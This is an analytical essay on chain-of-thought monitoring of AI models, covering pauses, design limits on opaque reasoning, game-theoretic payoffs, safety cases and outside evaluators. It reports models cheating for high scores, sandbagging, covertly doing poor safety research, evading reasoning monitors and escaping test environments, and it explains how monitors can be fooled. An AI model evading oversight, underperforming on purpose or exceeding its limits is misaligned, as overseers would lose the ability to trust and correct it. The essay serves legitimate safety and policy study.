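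Belrose thought a jump was likely because most proposals for a pause did not cover hardware. Chips would keep improving, and developers could use the better ones as soon as the pause ended. She cited a doubling of computing power per dollar every two and a half years, or a factor of 16 over ten years. At that rate, though, chips would improve by only about 32 percent during a 12-month pause. Matthew Barnett similarly argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that the jump grows with the length of the pause. Hardware alone gives little reason to expect rapid catch-up after a short pause, although unused ideas and money could speed it up.

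What a pause prohibits matters as much as its length. Suppose governments had limited only the size of training runs, and set the limit high enough to allow a base model like DeepSeek's. Developers could still have trained reasoning models, which takes little extra computing power, but stronger base models would have been delayed. In the illustration, readable reasoning would still appear in month 20 but might last until month 68, giving 48 months in which monitoring was useful.

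Belrose herself wrote that models would keep getting better during a pause because cheaper computing power would let them "brainstorm" at greater length and check their own work. The kind of pause she thought realistic might therefore have allowed something close to a reasoning model. AI Impacts, however, doubts that companies barred from larger training runs would instead make faster progress on algorithms, so reasoning models might have come on time but probably not early. It also notes that some better algorithms work only at larger scale, as DeepSeek found with its smallest models.

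Belrose also expected any real pause to leave out some countries. A pause in the United States alone could have stopped OpenAI from building o1 but not DeepSeek from building R1. DeepSeek might have taken longer, though, without o1 as proof that the approach worked. Safety researchers could then have read R1's chains of thought, but they would not have had the results of OpenAI's experiment with a monitor on its own frontier model.

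### What the earlier months are worth

The table counts only the months in which monitors are useful, as if safety researchers achieved nothing before they had the tool. A fairer comparison gives the earlier months some value too. Let a month of safety work with readable reasoning be worth 1, and a month without it be worth v. Up to the date of loss, the actual pace and the early pause with six months of catch-up then compare like this:

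- Actual pace: 20v + 36
- Early pause: 32v + 30

An early pause with partial catch-up adds 12 months of safety work without reasoning models and removes 6 months of work with them. If a month without these models is worth v months with them, the pause is worthwhile only if 12v is greater than 6, so v must be more than one half.

Christiano had used the same numbers in a comment on Conjecture's post. He supposed that faster progress takes away a year now and adds half a year later, when systems are more advanced. The loss and the gain are equal if time later is worth twice as much as time now. But he thought most safety research was worth less than a tenth as much as research done shortly before a catastrophe would be.

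This led him to guess that faster AI progress had been good on balance until about GPT-3 and harmful since. If OpenAI had built GPT-3 in 2010, he thought, the world would have had more time to respond to the risks, and further growth would have been slower because developers would already have used up the easy improvements. He also thought it fairly likely that he would change his mind about progress in 2023, if good safety research turned out to have begun only once researchers had systems that showed the risks they were worried about.

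Another commenter questioned whether fast progress now slows progress later. He described preliminary, unpublished work on AI and other technologies, in which a large advance seemed to have no effect on the rate of progress afterwards. This is weak evidence, because the dataset was small and the researchers had done no rigorous statistics. But if the pattern holds, later progress would not slow down to give back Christiano's half-year, and speeding up looks worse. By the same logic, a pause might lead to little catch-up afterwards and lose no useful time.

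For research on monitoring itself, v was probably well below one half. Before September 2024, researchers had produced a proposal, some faithfulness tests and an early monitor for agents. They learned most of what they now know about monitoring in the next two years. Part of the difference comes from more people working on the problem, but many joined because there was now something to study.

For safety as a whole, v could be much higher, because governments can write laws, companies can improve their security and researchers can study models' internal activity without a reasoning model. Grace's case for buying time rests largely on such work. Someone who cares mainly about monitoring could therefore reasonably oppose a pause in 2023 that someone with wider concerns would support.

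### The argument from luck

All of this assumes that progress eventually leads to readable reasoning. Korbak doubts that this was ever assured. In his 2025 talk, he recalls that ten years earlier researchers expected agents to be neural networks that reasoned in long lists of numbers, which people could have judged only by their behaviour. "But we were lucky," he says, because developers arrived at models that first learned human language and then learned to reason in it.

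On this view, faster progress could just as easily have brought capable agents that nobody could monitor, because what mattered was the order in which techniques arrived. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning became practical before any leading company had adopted an architecture that reasons mostly without writing. The reverse order was plausible, since Hao and colleagues had built a research model that reasoned partly in its internal states by 2024, the same year as o1.

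Luck probably played a smaller part in producing readable reasoning once large language models existed. They had already been trained on many people's written solutions, so rewarding correct answers was enough to make them reason at length in ordinary language. Latent reasoning would have had to start without such examples. Luck played a larger part earlier, when language models turned out to be a better route to general agents than training on games and simulations.

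Conjecture's writers also considered the dominance of large language models an accident, but a mostly unlucky one. Replying to Christiano, they said the field might have built AI from smaller specialised parts or explicit symbols instead, and that either would have been safer. They agreed that agents trained purely by reinforcement learning, without language, would have been worse.

A real slowdown might also have changed the order of events. The illustration stretches every date in proportion, but a slowdown would not have delayed research on every idea equally. Companies short of computing power might have looked harder for ways for models to reason without writing thousands of tokens, and found them first. Or they might have had time to agree to keep reasoning readable before anyone invested in an alternative. There is no good evidence about which is more likely.

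The role of luck in CoT monitoring is also a reason not to generalise from it to other safety tools. Developers can limit what an agent may access, or isolate it from the internet, without any advance in models' reasoning. Researchers can develop probes of a model's internal states on models that are far from the frontier. Evaluations of dangerous capabilities probably depend more on progress, since there is little to measure until models have some of those capabilities. The date a tool becomes possible should therefore be compared with the date it is needed separately for each tool.

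Capability progress can also make chain-of-thought monitoring harder. If rapid progress gets credit for the readable reasoning of 2024, it should also get blame for the shorter and more controllable chains of thought in GPT-6 Astra.

### Which premises decide the answer

In the illustration, slower progress helps if it delays the end of the useful period by more than it delays the beginning. Slowing progress by a factor of 1.5 delays the tool by 10 months, so the end has to move from month 56 to beyond month 66. If the end moves in full proportion, by 28 months to month 84, the useful period becomes 18 months longer. A little more than a third of that 28-month delay would be enough to break even.

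Whether the loss of readable reasoning would come that much later depends first on its cause. If growing capability causes it, slower progress would delay it proportionally. But companies could also cause it at any capability level, for example by shortening chains of thought to save money. The loss might then still come in month 56, leaving the slower world only 26 useful months instead of 36. OpenAI's study found both kinds of cause, which suggests that a slowdown would have postponed the loss, though perhaps not in full proportion.

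Slowing developers down might also fail to delay the danger. Suppose it arrives in month 60 whatever the slowed developers do. They still have 36 useful months at the actual pace, because reasoning becomes unreadable before the danger arrives, but only 30 at the slower pace, because the danger arrives first.

This worry is weaker than it looks from the arithmetic. If the danger still arrived on schedule, it would probably come from developers who had not slowed down, and their models would also have started to reason readably on the old schedule. A monitor at a cautious company could not have read those models' reasoning anyway. The loss would be in research, because cautious companies would have had less time to develop methods that others could copy.

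The argument that faster progress brought a safety benefit can be used against a pause, but its strength depends mainly on when the pause begins, what it prohibits and how it ends. The argument is strongest against a pause that began in 2023, stopped all work on capabilities and then ended abruptly. It is much weaker against a gradual slowdown, or against a limit on the largest training runs that left developers free to teach existing models to reason.

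## Slowing down to keep reasoning readable, or moving fast while it is readable

In late 2026, monitors could still learn a good deal from models' chains of thought (CoTs), though less from GPT-6 Astra's than from its predecessor's. Developers could respond by slowing down to spend longer at a stage where monitoring works. They could instead move quickly to get as much safety research as possible out of models that people can still monitor. Or they could keep their pace and agree not to build models that do most of their reasoning where monitors can't read it. These strategies overlap, and some researchers support more than one.

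### Slowing down while models are readable

In November 2026, in three public talks called the Hinton Lectures, Paul Christiano, who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, said, speaking for himself, that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He thought the chance would be about even if developers built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He thinks the world should probably slow down now, until it has the security, governance and risk management to slow down later, when it matters most.

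His main reasons are that he expects AI systems to speed up AI research within a year or two, and that he thinks current training produces models that pursue high scores and sometimes cheat to get them. Readable reasoning gives people who share his worries another reason to slow down early, because they can learn more from a month of studying a model while it still writes down what it is doing.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, argues in an essay on what he calls capability restraint that safety work takes time. If developers don't have enough time at each stage to make the next stage's models safe, he says, they will eventually build an unsafe one. AI systems can do much of this work, which helps because human researchers are few and slow, but those systems need time too.

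Carlsmith mainly wants the world to develop the ability to slow AI development, so that it can do so if the evidence gets worse. He also takes seriously that an international slowdown could concentrate power in whoever enforces it, let authoritarian governments gain ground, or build up an overhang of unused progress. He disagrees with campaigners who would give up on technical safety research and work almost entirely on slowing AI down.

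OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote in September that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to responsibly keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He expected and hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards.

A slowdown may only delay the loss of readable reasoning if growing capability is what makes models harder to monitor. Suppose monitors stop working once a model can solve a two-hour problem without writing anything. A slowdown might move that point from 2027 to 2029, but the 2029 model will be just as hard to monitor as the 2027 model would have been. The extra two years help only if people use them to find another way to supervise such models.

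The decline also has causes other than capability. In its November study, OpenAI linked better reasoning without a CoT to some changes in architecture and to lower perplexity in the base model, which means it predicts text more accurately. The study also found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its CoT. A limit on the size of base models would therefore slow only one source of the decline. Developers who could not build larger models might even do more reinforcement learning.

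A slowdown would also give researchers time to find out whether they can reverse the decline. *Monitorability Is Trainable* gives some reason to hope they can. The extra training that exposed a larger share of the Qwen model's cheating also made two other degraded models easier to monitor, one with a compressed CoT and one trained on artificial documents. It helped monitors predict unsafe answers from models that nobody had degraded, too. It is unclear whether the same training would work on a frontier model whose CoT has become less readable for several reasons at once.

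### Using readable models before they disappear

Few people, if any, seem to argue outright that developers should move faster because reasoning is readable. Korbak and colleagues wanted developers to preserve monitorability, although the title of their 2025 joint paper calls it a "fragile opportunity", which might sound like a reason to hurry.

The case for speed has to be put together from arguments that people have made for other purposes. Christiano argued in 2023 that safety research done close to the danger is worth much more than research done long before it. If readable models will be gone in a year or two whatever a careful company does, the company should do as much of that research as it can before then. Another argument is that if a careful company slows down, a rival that cares less about readable reasoning may build the most capable models, and researchers may never see what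 those models were thinking.

Readable models can also provide evidence that changes people's minds. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project had thought that powerful AI would probably be misaligned if it arrived soon, but that its chains of thought would give people plenty of evidence of the misalignment. He had expected this to make governments and companies more likely to respond sensibly. The Hugging Face investigation fits that hope, because readers could see agents writing that the target was off limits.

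Some questions are also much easier to study in readable models. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), OpenAI checked how often six of its models wrote that they suspected someone was testing them. They did so in 57 to 83.7 percent of attempts at one test, depending on the model, but in 4.6 to 23.5 percent of the real sessions OpenAI analysed from Codex, its coding tool. A researcher who knows this will be more careful about assuming that a model behaves in use as it does in a test. Without written reasoning, the researcher would have to infer the suspicion from the model's behaviour or internal activity.

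But a company can do research quickly without building its next model quickly. It could stop at GPT-5.6 Sol, which was easier to monitor than Astra, and have hundreds of people study it. If it instead uses that time to train a successor, it shortens the period the strategy depends on, when its best model is readable.

However, an older model may not show the behaviour that matters. Astra, the newer model, did covertly poor work on safety research, for example, while Sol did not. Researchers who had stayed with Sol could not have studied this behaviour in it. But Astra's CoT mostly contained no obvious decision to do badly, so researchers had less text to help them understand a more important problem.

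That case is also a warning about the most attractive version of the strategy, which is to have AI systems do the safety research. A company that hopes to get years of work from its models in a few months needs models that are good at research and that it can trust, or at least monitor.

Reading a model's chain of thought can make a monitor worse at catching violations. In a simulated security task, AISI had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations by GPT-6 Astra. Exame reports that the monitor missed 19 percent of the violations when given only the actions and 51 percent when also given the full chain of thought. Persuasive excuses in the text or blind spots shared by models from the same family might explain the difference. OpenAI gave neither the number of cases nor a reason, so this is only one odd result. But a company that rushes to use readable reasoning would need to check that it does not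 mislead its monitors.

### Restricting the design and leaving the pace alone

A third group of researchers wants developers to rule out the most opaque designs. Korbak wrote after Astra's release that the day a leading laboratory trained a frontier-scale model with unmonitorable reasoning would be "one of the darkest in the current AI era". He did not think Astra was such a model, and he wanted the laboratories to jointly commit never to build one. Daniel Kokotajlo, another author of the joint paper, urged Pachocki to help set up an industry-wide standard and said it would need careful technical specifications as well as political will. Jasmine Wang called for several laboratories to commit to avoiding "neuralese", a nickname for reasoning in internal vectors instead of words.

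Davies and Bearman summarise a proposal by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, who also co-wrote the joint paper, to put the burden of proof on developers. Under the proposal, companies would preserve transparent architectures through commitments or possibly regulation, and any company that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that its model was no harder to monitor. *Suspicious Minds*, by the legal scholar Winter (2026), takes a similar position out of concern for accountability, arguing that companies must not gain capability in ways that reduce people's ability to scrutinise AI.

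Unlike a pause, a design limit would let companies keep improving their models in every other way, but it would need a definition. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that Ryan Greenblatt and Pachocki, who were on opposing sides of the dispute over Astra, had both co-written the 2025 warning. That paper named opaque architectures as a threat but set no numerical limit that could have settled whether Astra had gone too far.

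Opaque serial depth, the longest computation a model can do without producing readable text, could supply that figure. Suppose the companies had agreed to limit frontier models to twice the depth of GPT-4. The limit would forbid a model that repeats its layers a hundred times before each token. By Pachocki's account, it would have allowed Astra, despite the large jump in what Astra can do without writing. A depth limit would therefore guard against a sudden collapse in readability but might do little about a steady decline.

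*What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* proposes a rule based on results instead. Laboratories would agree to use a model internally only if it cannot complete sophisticated sabotage without a monitor catching it, even when testers try hard to bring out its abilities. The monitor could use the CoT, tools for studying the model's internal activity or anything else the laboratory uses in practice. A laboratory that failed the test could improve its monitoring or undo whatever made the model less readable. People who distrust CoT monitoring could also accept this rule, since it does not require relying on CoTs.

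One reply to that proposal is that by the time a company can run the test, it has already spent a great deal on the model and badly wants to use it. Staff will argue over whether the testers tried too hard and whether the simulated sabotage resembles real use. If the model still fails, starting again with another architecture is enormously expensive, so the company will probably try to patch the problem with a little extra training. A rule about architecture would settle the matter before the company spends the money. Another objection in the reply is that sabotage tests cover only behaviour that someone thought to look for, while a readable CoT can reveal things nobody expected.

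The proposal's defender answers that it is easier to get a new architecture withdrawn once there is clear evidence of harm. The critic doubts that the evidence would arrive in time. A new architecture might make little difference in its first model but let silent reasoning improve faster with each later one. Suppose silent reasoning doubles with every generation under the old design and triples under the new one, both starting from 4 minutes. After one generation, the figures are 8 and 12 minutes, a difference that might be noise. After four, they are 64 and 324 minutes, but by then the company has built everything around the new design. The critic suggests adopting both kinds of limit. This seems sensible, because the architecture rule covers the case where evidence comes too late, and the sabotage test covers models that become opaque in other ways.

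Some people at OpenAI think this puts too much weight on text. Joshua Achiam argued that readable chains of thought were always too fragile to support long-term safety, and that it was a mistake to coordinate everyone around them. Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation replied that people shouldn't break a useful tool early just because it will eventually fail, when nothing can yet replace it. The disagreement depends partly on how soon a replacement will come. One OpenAI employee predicted that within a year, monitors that read a model's internal activity would be at least as good as CoT monitors. Greenblatt thought this could happen, but mainly because CoT monitors might lose nearly all their value by then.

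### Who gains by breaking a limit

Companies will keep to a limit on design only if they expect to do better by keeping it than by breaking it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two developers, A and B, agree to build only models with readable reasoning. If both keep the agreement or both break it, neither has an advantage and each makes a profit of 10. If only one breaks it, that developer makes 14 and the other makes 6. Opaque models also increase the chance of a disaster that hurts both companies. A's payoff is its profit minus the chance of a disaster times what the disaster would cost A.

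| What the developers do | A's profit | Chance of disaster | A's payoff if a disaster costs it 20 | A's payoff if a disaster costs it 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the limit | 10 | 5% | 9 | 7 |
| Only A breaks it | 14 | 15% | 11 | 5 |
| Only B breaks it | 6 | 15% | 3 | −3 |
| Both break it | 10 | 20% | 6 | −2 |

If A counts a disaster as a loss of 20, it does better by breaking the limit whatever B does. It gets 11 instead of 9 if B keeps the limit, and 6 instead of 3 if B breaks it. If B reasons in the same way, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which both break the limit and get 6, although both could have had 9 by keeping it.

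If A puts the harm at 60, it does best by matching B's choice. If B keeps the limit, A gets 7 by keeping it too and only 5 by breaking it. But if B breaks the limit, A loses slightly less by also breaking it. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them take part. If A put the harm at 100, it would keep the limit whatever B did.

Carlsmith thinks the race to build very powerful AI may be closer to a stag hunt than people assume. In his example, the risk of human extinction is 50 percent if your country builds superintelligence first, 60 percent if a rival does, and 10 percent if neither rushes. You have a reason to rush if the rival is rushing, but if it is holding back, rushing raises the risk from 10 to 50 percent, and winning may not be worth that.

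In a stag hunt, each side's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With a disaster cost of 60, A should keep the limit as long as it thinks B is less than two-thirds likely to break it. A false rumour could push A's estimate above that. Pachocki had this kind of worry when he answered the press report about Astra's architecture.

One sceptic can also make the agreement fail. If A rates the harm from a disaster at 60 but B rates it at 20, B will break the limit whatever A does, and A will then do slightly better by breaking it too. Carlsmith similarly argues that countries or companies that do not believe in the risk will rush whatever the others do.

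Penalties can change the choice even for a company that cares little about disasters. Suppose inspectors have a 50 percent chance of catching a developer that breaks the limit, and the penalty is 8, for an average penalty of 4. With a disaster cost of 20, A's payoff for breaking the limit alone falls from 11 to 7, less than the 9 it gets by keeping it. If B breaks the limit, A gets 2 by breaking it too and 3 by keeping it. In this example, imperfect inspections are enough to make keeping the limit A's better choice whatever B does, provided the penalty is large.

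### Whether outsiders could check

Companies guard their architectures closely, so an agreement needs a way to check architectures without making them public. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators could interview staff and give them a safe way to report false statements, without seeing the architecture. The company would publish its method for calculating opaque serial depth and apply the same method to models whose designs are public. It could then report, for example, that its most widely used model has 1.8 times the depth of a particular open model.

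The checks would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, including prototypes the company never plans to release. Including prototypes is a good choice because a company loses much less by dropping an opaque prototype than a finished product. The proposal also asks companies to publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability, and to disclose roughly how much computing power and how many researchers they devote to designs that could allow more hidden reasoning.

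Interviews would probably expose a hundredfold increase in depth, since many employees would know about it. They would be less reliable for small changes or for projects that only a few people understand. Redwood Research acknowledges that depth is an incomplete measure of hidden communication. Agents could pass parts of their internal memory to one another without adding much depth, and monitors would have no messages to read.

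It therefore also proposes testing what models can do. Evaluators could measure whether a new method improves silent reasoning more than the model's general improvement would predict. They could also test how often a model completes a hidden side task without a monitor catching it, first with a simple request, then with a carefully optimised prompt, and then after extra training, because a model might otherwise do badly on purpose. These tests take more work than calculating depth, and their results are more open to dispute.

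### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed some of their work in 2026, which shows that leading companies can stop when they have a strong enough reason. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that in August OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it tightened network access, permissions and the isolation of its research systems, after an unreleased model reached outside systems during a cybersecurity test. The run resumed ten days after the announcement. At the end of August, Anthropic said it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September and held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

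These pauses were mainly responses to agents that had escaped their test environments or exceeded their limits, not attempts to keep reasoning readable. They do not seem to have kept it readable either, since GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading CoT monitors in some tests. But this is weak evidence against slowing down to preserve readability, because the pauses lasted only a few weeks and were spent on network security, so they cannot show what a year of work on monitorability would achieve.

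OpenAI also promised in Astra's system card that it "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit" unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. It did not say what the limit is or how it will measure it. When it released GPT-6.2 Astra two months later, outsiders could not tell whether the new model was close to the limit, well within it or covered by the exception. Because competitors cannot see the limit, the promise gives them little reassurance and does less to prevent a race than a published number would.

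### Safety cases that depend on readable reasoning

A company could make such a promise more precise by writing a safety case, a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. OpenAI proposed safety cases for frontier training in September 2026, and in November called monitorability "a core pillar" of them. If monitorability weakens, the company has to find other evidence or accept that it can no longer make the case.

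Julian Schulz had described in 2025 how a safety case could use CoT monitoring, in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*. His version has two parts:

1. Without its chain of thought, the model cannot carry out the dangerous act.
2. If the model uses its chain of thought to work out how to carry out the act, a monitor will catch it.

Suppose a company's model might copy itself to an outside server. Testers first stop the model from writing any reasoning and check that it cannot copy itself. They then let it reason and check that a monitor notices whenever it plans to escape. If both tests succeed, the model cannot escape without writing out its reasoning, and the monitor will notice any plan to escape in that reasoning. The company would still need separate arguments for every other route to a catastrophe.

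Both parts are hard to establish. If testers prevent a model from writing in its usual reasoning space, it may use its answer as a scratchpad instead, and they would then overestimate what it can do without written reasoning. They might also underestimate this ability, because some models can use meaningless filler text to do extra computation, and a model might deliberately underperform.

Any safety case for Astra faces a serious problem, because OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch Astra failing on purpose. Astra is also better at working without written reasoning, so fewer dangerous acts, especially quick ones, require it to write out reasoning that a monitor could read.

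For the second part, Schulz sets a strict standard for companies that want to rely on monitoring in everyday use. If any prompt enables the model to evade the monitor, the company should assume the model can evade it in everyday use too, because a widely used model may come across instructions for evasion. When OpenAI told Astra to evade monitors that read only its CoT, it evaded some of them, so those monitors could not support a case by this standard. Monitors that also read its actions were much better at detecting sabotage.

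The standard is looser if the company uses monitoring only to test a model before release and then argues that the model is trustworthy. The company can control what the model reads during the tests, and the monitor has to work only for that period. This approach best suits a strategy of using readable models while they last. But the result applies only to the tested model, and each less readable successor would need a new case, based on weaker evidence.

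### Disclosure and outside evaluators

Davies and Bearman's November 2026 framework would have companies report regularly on five conditions that CoT monitoring depends on. This asks less of companies than a limit or a safety case would. Davies and Bearman chose its measures from 21 candidates, which they scored for how informative, practical and easy to verify they were.

| Condition | How it can fail | What the company would report |
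|---|---|---|
| The model needs a written CoT for complex reasoning | It reasons in its internal states | Access for qualified outsiders to raw reasoning and details of the architecture |
| People can read the CoT | It drifts into compressed or private language | A legibility score from 0 to 4 |
| The CoT reflects the model's actual reasoning | The model rationalises or hides information in its wording | Results from several kinds of faithfulness test |
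| The monitor catches harmful behaviour | The monitor is weak, misled or colluding with the model | The share of harmful behaviour it misses |
| Reading the CoT helps | The text is too poor to add anything to the record of actions | The difference between monitoring with and without it |

Each condition depends on the ones before it, so if one fails, the later ones become much less useful. If measures of several conditions get worse together, the earliest condition affected suggests where the trouble began. In AISI's test with GPT-6.2 Astra, the monitor did worse after reading the reasoning, which would count as a failure of the last condition in that setting.

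Disclosure takes little effort and does not require companies to change their models, so it is easier to adopt than a limit. It is also weaker, because a company can report a decline in readability and carry on. It could still help in the stag hunt by showing each developer whether its rivals are keeping their models readable. Google DeepMind made a useful disclosure in October, when it said that its new model, Gemini 4 Argon, was harder to monitor than past models but that its reasoning remained legible and informative, with no spontaneous attempts to obscure it. It also found that Argon had no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro at equal length. If those results are right, a more capable model does not always have more control over its CoT.

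Outsiders need access to check such claims, and companies began to offer more of it in the autumn. According to Davies and Bearman, Google DeepMind said it may let evaluators see raw chains of thought when this is proportionate to a particular purpose. On 15 October Anthropic said it would "generally seek" to share architectural information with outside evaluators when it is highly relevant to a risk assessment. Anthropic also warned of leaks, and both statements leave the decision with the company.

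On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside groups, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is placing a team of six inside the company for four months, according to thezvi in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One of the four claims it will assess is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt by a model to subvert its safeguards. This claim is close to the second part of Schulz's safety case. The independent team will have access to training checkpoints and monitoring systems to test it.

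Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information but not merely unfavourable findings, and Apollo can explain how any removals affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged in September.

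Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already had a business partnership. A group of evaluators argues in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs they assess. An evaluator that depends on a company for other work may hesitate to report that the reasoning of the company's models has become unreadable.

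### From promises to rules

Six American AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. Under the Accord, each company should set up internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside assessments and a board committee that receives the results. None of these commitments restricts model design or the pace of development. Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* judges the Accord by the American government's standards for agreements with companies over foreign investment, which must be effective, verifiable and enforceable. The Accord is worded as what the companies "believe" they "should" do, so nobody can show that one of them has broken it.

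The companies did commit more firmly to meeting regularly to establish safety standards. Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83* says this could be the most important part of the document because of competition law. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called on companies to work together to "pace the frontier", but said they would need a narrow government waiver to avoid breaching antitrust law. A lawsuit already accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google of agreeing to slow the improvement of their products. An agreement not to use a more efficient architecture might lead to a similar complaint, so it may need the same legal protection as an agreement to slow down.

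A law that applied to every company would avoid that problem and would also bind the sceptic in the payoff table. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) says OpenAI is pushing for mandatory national safety rules based on capability, and will support state laws until Congress acts. These rules would apply once a model could do something dangerous. A company could comply with them while building a model whose reasoning nobody can read, unless the rules also covered monitorability.
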